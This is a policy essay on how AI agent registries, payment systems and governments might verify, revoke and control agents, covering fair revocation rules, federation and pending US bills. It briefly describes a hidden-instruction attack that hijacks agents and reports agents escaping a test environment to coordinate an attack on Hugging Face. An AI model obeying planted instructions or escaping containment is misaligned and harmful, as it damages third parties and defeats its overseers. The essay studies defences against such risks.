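### A fair way to revoke an agent

The law gives the varnish maker so little that it would depend mostly on the registry's own rules. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give reasons when they suspend a customer for illegal content or breaking their terms, but it classes certificate authorities among services that merely pass information along, to which this duty does not apply. An agent registry might fall into either group. It should therefore promise fair treatment in its contracts and not wait for a court to decide. For a revocation that the owner hasn't requested, the rules could work like this:

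1. The registry notifies the agent's owner through a contact that doesn't depend on the agent. In ordinary cases, such as out-of-date company details, the owner has 14 days to correct the problem before losing the identity.
2. The notice names the rule and includes the evidence, apart from details that would help an attacker. If the varnish maker had seen the thief's domain in the notice, it could have pointed out the extra letter within minutes.
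3. The registry must answer the owner's reply within a fixed time, such as two working days. If it misses the deadline in an ordinary case, the agent keeps its identity.
4. The owner can appeal to someone who works for neither the registry nor a competing seller, and who can restore the identity, correct the public record and award limited compensation.
5. In an emergency the registry may suspend an agent first and give notice immediately afterwards. A person must review the suspension within 24 hours, and it lapses after three days unless a second person signs the reasons for extending it.

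Under the lapse rule, an understaffed registry might let a thief back in. But without the rule, understaffing would hurt only the suspended firms, and the registry would have little reason to hire more reviewers.

Domain name disputes are a precedent for the independent appeal. Since 1999, trademark owners have been able to take them to outside panels instead of a court. The World Intellectual Property Organization, the largest provider of these panels, handled more than 6,000 cases in 2024 and charges $1,500 for a simple one. Cases typically take about two months, which would be far too long for the varnish maker, but they show that outsiders can settle many disputes about online identities at a modest price.

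### Is fair process too slow for software?

In an emergency, a registry should be able to suspend an agent without advance notice, because an agent can send hundreds of fraudulent invoices while a person reads one complaint. The need for speed is a much weaker reason to skip the rest of the process, since software can send the notice and the evidence in the same second as it suspends the agent. Only the review and the appeal need people, and both can happen after the suspension.

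How sure the registry should be before it suspends an agent depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose a false agent would steal €6,000 during the day before the review, while suspending an honest one would cost its owner €1,500. If *p* is the probability that the agent is false, suspending it is the cheaper choice on average when

6,000*p* > 1,500(1 − *p*), or *p* > 20%.

So the registry should sometimes suspend agents that are probably honest. If the probability of wrongdoing is 25%, three of every four suspended firms would have done nothing wrong. That is tolerable if the suspension lasts a day and the registry compensates them, but not if it lasts nine days and they bear the loss. Quick suspension therefore makes the later review more necessary. The registry should also penalise people who knowingly file false reports, or a competitor could take the varnish maker offline whenever it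 liked.

Cost is a better objection than speed. Suppose a registry revokes 10,000 identities a day, 9,900 of them at the owners' request. If owners appeal half of the remaining 100, and each appeal takes four hours of staff time at €60 an hour, the appeals cost €12,000 a day, or about €4.4 million a year. A nonprofit could struggle to pay that. It could charge a fee and refund it to successful appellants, but the fee must be low enough for a six-person firm to afford. A large seller of agents might then file thousands of hopeless appeals to wear the registry down. Raising the fee with each appellant's number of failed appeals would help keep it affordable for small firms and discourage mass filing.

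The registry can also reduce the harm from its mistakes by suspending only some of an agent's activities. The thief's fraud depended on directing money to a new bank account. Until a reviewer had checked the report, the registry could have told gateways to hold payments to any new account the varnish maker's agent supplied, while letting the agent keep taking orders. The Cork firm would then have kept most of its €1,500 a day, even though the registry had picked the wrong agent.

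## Should governments or several independent operators run some of the layers?

If a government agency had revoked the varnish maker's agent by mistake, the firm could probably have demanded reasons and asked a court to review the decision. It has few such rights against a private registry, which is one argument for public ownership. Another way to limit a registry's power is to divide the work among several operators, so that no single operator can shut a firm out.

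### Chan's case for a limited government role

Chan argues in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* that companies will build most of the infrastructure for agents without government help. Chan is a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI and led the earlier study of agent infrastructure. Chan expects companies to offer spending limits, undo functions and previews of an agent's next actions because customers prefer agents they can control. Companies will also build ways for agents to deal with websites and with each other, Chan argues, because an agent that can't place an order is of little use.

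But few customers choose an agent for its effect on everyone else. In Chan's hypothetical example, several businesses use the same company's agent to manage their stock, and an attacker hijacks the agents at all of them by hiding an instruction on a supplier's website. Each business's loss may be too small to justify paying for an investigation on its own, a problem that also affects the upkeep of shared software.

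To catch such failures, companies could pool anonymised reports of what their agents do. They could also agree on a "circuit breaker" that restricts agents in an emergency, as stock exchanges pause trading in a crash. Chan expects companies to do some of this to protect their industry's reputation, but thinks competition will discourage them from sharing enough. The US created its Financial Stability Oversight Council only after the 2008 financial crisis.

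Even systems that companies do build might be insecure, favour some agents over others or refuse to work with competing systems. Chan sees reasons to worry about all three but little evidence so far. He therefore thinks the only job that clearly needs a government is letting others check official identity documents, for example by publishing the key that verifies them. The varnish maker's agent could then prove that it acts for a registered Irish company. Otherwise, governments should mainly watch. Consumer agencies could test new agents, and cyber-security agencies could look for weaknesses. If they found serious problems, governments could regulate the companies, set up a public institution to do the work, or bring companies together to write standards.

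### How the argument has held up

Companies have built controls, as Chan expected, but a firm can only use them on agents it knows about. Most organisations have no reliable way to tell how many unauthorised agents are running in their systems, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026). Gottheimer is promoting his own bill, and some of its supporters sell tools for finding agents, but the claim is consistent with evidence from Otsuka and colleagues that nearly half of organisations run agents on shared access keys.

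Chan was also right that agents would get common ways to communicate. The MCP and A2A protocols spread quickly without government backing, and one foundation now hosts both. Websites have been less welcoming to agents that make purchases than he expected. Amazon has blocked Meta's shopping agent and plans to block others, while offering its own assistant. A shop that earns money from advertisements may prefer losing some sales to letting agents in, so regulators now have a good reason to examine neutrality.

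The most serious new evidence is of harm to outsiders. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, reports that the evaluator METR investigated and found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of these agents carried out the attack.

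The incident shows that many agents can cause harm together, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI lacked an incentive to prevent the harm, since OpenAI may have misjudged its defences. The agents were also being tested, so a registry of deployed agents might not have listed them.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, supports Chan's point about incentives more directly. It argues that when agents from different organisations interact, some failures are beyond the reach of any one organisation's controls, and it identifies gaps that voluntary coalitions can't close. The report offers an analytical framework and doesn't measure how often such failures happen, but it makes Chan's advice to watch and wait look weak for these risks. A government can't monitor failures across companies if the companies may keep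 their records private. But it could require them to report incidents without itself owning any of their systems.

### Using payments as a check on agents

Governments already have a great deal of influence over payment systems, which many agents need. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton proposes using these systems to monitor agents and, if necessary, stop them. Denton works in payments operations at the Bank of England and wrote the post for its staff blog, which publishes authors' own views, not the Bank's.

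Denton thinks the idea is workable because payments are easy to count and most pass through a small number of banks, card networks and messaging systems. These institutions can see payments and block them, and the law already makes them do so to enforce sanctions and prevent money laundering. The checks don't have to catch everything, as long as they make harmful activity difficult enough. He suggests five possible rules:

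- Owners would register any wallet that an agent controls.
- Payment companies would tighten control over the software connections that agents use.
- Agents' wallets would have limits on the purpose, number or size of payments.
- Unusual payments would trigger a warning and go to someone for review.
- Authorities would prepare powers in advance to cut agents off in a dangerous situation.

Payments people make themselves would stay as they are. A central bank might hold the emergency powers and a consumer regulator might keep the register, or a new authority could do both.

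Denton calls the approach reversible because a government can relax it if fears about agents turn out to be exaggerated. Raising a spending limit is easier than recalling a model that thousands of people have copied. But the government can't reverse the effects of a mistake as easily as it can relax a rule. If a bank freezes the varnish maker's agent for nine days, unfreezing it doesn't bring back the lost orders.

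Reviewing unusual payments could also take a lot of staff time. Suppose agents make two million payments a day, of which 200 are fraudulent, and the system flags 90% of the fraudulent payments and 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 180 fraudulent payments and about 20,000 honest ones. If each review took three minutes, reviewers would spend about 1,000 hours a day, and fewer than one in 100 flagged payments would be fraudulent. Banks could reduce the work by reviewing only large payments to new accounts, which would still cover the false €9,000 varnish invoice.

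The proposal would miss agents that pass for people. A household's agent can type stored card details into a checkout, and the bank may not be able to tell that an agent made the purchase. Agents could also use cryptocurrency. Denton replies that they would still need an exchange to turn it into ordinary money, and exchanges can be monitored too. This is a good answer until agents can buy most of what they need directly with cryptocurrency.

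A bigger gap is that payment controls don't stop harm that involves no payment. Denton argues that AI systems without access to money "cannot act at a meaningful scale", but the agents that attacked Hugging Face got in through software vulnerabilities. Payment controls are therefore a promising defence against fraud and against agents that try to rent more computing power, but a poor one against hacking or spam.

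### The case against state ownership

Denton would have governments set rules for a system that private companies mostly run. Owning the system would give a government more power than setting its rules. A government that ran the furniture maker's gateway could see every supplier the firm paid and every request it refused, and one that ran the registry could revoke the agents of a newspaper or charity it disliked.

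A government can demand records or revocations from a private operator, but the operator may challenge the demand in court or make it public. A state-owned registry has no independent operator to do either. Publishing revocation lists instead of answering queries would reduce surveillance, but the government could still revoke.

Chan adds that governments may lack the skill to build such systems, that people may avoid them for fear of surveillance or censorship, and that lobbying could weaken them. Funding would depend on politics. The US government contract for the CVE catalogue, for example, nearly lapsed.

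National rivalry may be the hardest of these problems. Chinese and American banks would each be reluctant to let the other country's agency decide which agents they accept. Each country might build its own registry, and a furniture maker that bought from both countries would then need two identities. The internet's naming system faced a similar problem.

### How the US gave up its role in internet naming

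The internet needs one agreed master list of top-level domains, such as .com and .ie. A Californian nonprofit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), has coordinated the list since 1998. Until 2016 it did so under a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency that had to approve each change.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*, NTIA never refused a change that ICANN asked for. The approvals were clerical, but many people valued NTIA's contract with ICANN as a "backstop" in case ICANN went bankrupt, failed at its job or fell under the control of one interest group. The contract also gave the US more influence than other governments had. In 2013 the organisations that coordinate the internet's technical systems called for all governments to take part on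 an equal footing.

NTIA announced in March 2014 that it would give up its stewardship of the IANA functions, but not to another government or an intergovernmental body. Critics in Congress feared that hostile governments or the United Nations would gain influence anyway, and tried to deny NTIA the money for the handover. NTIA described the handover as the final step in a commitment that three administrations had supported. ICANN announced in *Stewardship of IANA Functions Transitions to Global Internet Community* (Jett, 2016) that the contract had expired on 1 October 2016. The foreign takeover that critics feared has not happened in the ten years since.

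ICANN's customers took over part of the US government's job. Five regional registries distribute internet addresses from a global pool that ICANN manages. Their contract with ICANN sets the standard of service it owes them, and took effect when the US government's contract ended, according to ARIN's *IANA Stewardship Transition Completed* (2016). ICANN moved the domain name work to a new subsidiary, which ICANN itself oversees. A committee of customers monitors the subsidiary's performance, and there are wider reviews from time to time.

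The arrangement for addresses is more convincing, because the registries are separate from ICANN and don't have to judge their own subsidiary. It was also agreed more quickly, because outside groups already had contracts with ICANN for addresses and technical codes, and they finished their proposals by January 2015. The proposal for names took longer, because ICANN did that work itself and people disagreed over whether a new body should oversee it. A registry of agents could avoid that disagreement by giving banks and other users a joint contract with its operator from the start.

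### How US sanctions removed Linux maintainers

ICANN remained subject to US law after its contract with the US government ended, because it stayed in California. US law can affect even projects that no government owns. In 2024, the Linux kernel project removed several Russian developers from its list of maintainers to comply with US sanctions.

That October Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, removed several people from the kernel's list of maintainers, citing "various compliance requirements". He removed 11, according to The Insider's *11 Russians removed from Linux kernel software development project*. Serge Semin, one of them, wrote that he had repeatedly asked what the requirements were and received no explanation.

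Bottomley (2024), another maintainer, apologised to him on the kernel's mailing list and summarised the legal advice, which was that nobody could be on the list of maintainers if their employer was under US sanctions or belonged to a company that was. He wrote that all of Linux's infrastructure and many of its maintainers were in the US, so "we can't ignore the requirements of US law". Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, supported the removals, according to The Record's *Linux creator approves de-listing of several kernel maintainers associated with Russia*.

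The US had a legitimate interest in limiting the influence of sanctioned companies over software that much of the world uses, but the process was poor. The maintainers lost their positions before anyone told them why, and at least one of them, Abylay Ospan, was back on the list of maintainers by early November, as an LWN reader pointed out.

The case shows that a foundation can be neutral between companies without being neutral between countries. The removed maintainers lost their official roles, but they could still copy and use Linux. If a registry revoked an agent's identity, the agent would lose much more, because other firms would stop dealing with it. Moving the registry to Brussels or Geneva wouldn't solve the problem, since the EU and Switzerland have sanctions laws too.

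### Sharing the work among several operators

Under federation, several organisations run parts of a service and follow common rules. Xu (2026), in *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper*, sets out a design for agent identities that divides the work between a root, registrars and discovery services. Xu works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. For the varnish maker's agent, the design would work like this:

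1. A committee votes on which organisations may act as registrars or discovery services, and in which fields, such as manufacturing. It records each decision on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to rewrite.
2. The root gives each approved organisation a signed credential. An organisation needs both the committee's approval and the root's credential to operate.
3. The varnish maker chooses a registrar, which confirms that the firm controls the agent's key and sends the application to the root.
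4. The root accepts or rejects the application. If it accepts, it signs a record of the agent's identity, and other servers distribute copies.
5. A discovery service checks the root's signature and lists the agent, provided that the agent is in its field.
6. The Dublin workshop's agent finds the listing, checks the signatures and makes contact.

This design would make some kinds of capture harder. The root's operator can't license allies as registrars without the committee's agreement, and the committee can suspend a registrar that vouches for impostors. But every identity still needs the root's acceptance, so whoever controls the root can keep any agent out. Xu acknowledges that a compromised root or a captured committee could produce evidence that looked valid. The design also works only under a single root, and Xu leaves linking independent roots to future work. If China and the US each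 ran a root, they would not yet have an agreed way to recognise each other's agents.

Most registrations can still go through one registrar when several are available. Xu's public pilot listed 22,088 agents, tools and other resources, and 86% of them came through the registrar labelled "Official Registrar".

Federation can make a service much more reliable. A gateway that depends on one revocation service with 99.9% uptime will be without it for about 8.8 hours a year. If the gateway can use either of two such services, and they fail independently, it will be without both for only about 32 seconds a year. But if both run the same software, one bug could stop them at the same time.

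### When operators disagree about a revocation

Copies of a registry take time to synchronize. In Xu's tests, every discovery service eventually received every new record. About 5,000 records took 21 to 24 seconds on a single computer, while in an earlier experiment with three machines, 2,000 records took about eight minutes. Xu timed only registrations, but a similar delay would matter more for revocations, because a thief could keep sending invoices through any operator that hadn't yet received the revocation.

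Operators may also disagree about whether to revoke an agent at all. Suppose five operators judge agents independently. Each has a 1% chance of wrongly revoking a given honest agent, and a 20% chance of failing to revoke a given bad one. The results depend on how many operators must agree:

| Rule | An honest agent loses its identity | A bad agent keeps its identity |
|---|---|---|
| A single operator decides | 1% | 20% |
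| Any one of the five can revoke | 4.9% | 0.03% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.001% | 5.8% |

Requiring three of the five operators to agree reduces both errors compared with a single operator. It also protects against capture, because a company would have to control three operators to exclude a competitor. But it takes longer, and much of the benefit disappears if all five rely on the same misread report. The operators could let any one of them suspend an agent for a day and require three to agree to a permanent revocation.

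No voting rule can settle a conflict between national laws. If the US put the varnish maker's parent company under sanctions and the EU did not, an American operator would have to drop the agent while an Irish one could keep it. The agent might then work in Dublin but not in New York, which would be inconvenient for the firm but better than the agent losing its identity everywhere because the only registry was American.

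Federation is also expensive, since five operators would need more than 20 people just to keep one engineer each on duty around the clock.

### What pending bills would let governments do

Several bills in the US Congress would give the government powers over agents already in use. None had become law by early December 2026, and any that don't pass before the current Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced. Proposals elsewhere are less specific. Denton makes a personal proposal, and Reid and colleagues map the gaps for the Australian government without recommending how to fill them. The EU has laws in force, but they don't mention agent registries.

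The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a draft from June, comes closest to a public registry. It would make companies that offer agents register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before their agents could use a special access channel to large online platforms. The FTC could remove a company from the register if its agents harmed users or misused their data. NIST would choose or write standards for checking an agent's identity and withdrawing its permission in real time.

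The draft would also limit platforms, which it defines as those with more than 50 million US customers. A platform that blocked an agent on security grounds would have to give its reasons to the agent's provider and the FTC, and allow time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider could appeal to the FTC, which would publish the platform's report. Amazon would therefore have to justify its security complaints about Meta's agent to the FTC. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the draft does not cover agents that operate a user's own browser, as Perplexity's does, or settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake.

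Under the draft, private certifiers could vouch for agents as long as no single agent provider or platform supplied most of their revenue. This is a weak test of independence, because a certifier could earn 45% of its income from OpenAI and 45% from Google and still pass.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler introduced in September, would use the government's power as a customer. NIST would write standards for finding agents, verifying who runs them and revoking their access. Federal agencies and their contractors would have to apply the standards, while other organisations could treat them as guidance. GoDaddy, which runs the Agent Name Service's live registry, and Infoblox, which developed DNS-AID, support the bill. Their expertise is useful, but a federal standard that favoured their systems could make one of those systems a chokepoint. NIST could reduce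 that risk by requiring agencies to accept identities from several issuers.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the government a much stronger power by letting the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow down or shut down an AI system capable of catastrophic harm (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). According to a report on the office's site, the bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and earn their companies at least $500 million a year.

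These powers apply to systems in use, whereas Warner's separate Secure AI Development Act would require secure testing of the most advanced models before release. But the order would go to the model's developer, not to a registry or gateway. If the developer shut down the whole model, the furniture maker's purchasing agent would stop along with the dangerous agents. Developers would also have to be able to suspend individual accounts, which would usually do less damage.

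A developer that ignored a shutdown order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, about 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company the bill would cover. But a company that earned $36.5 billion a year from its model, or $100 million a day, could pay the maximum penalty and still keep $80 million of revenue for each day it disobeyed.
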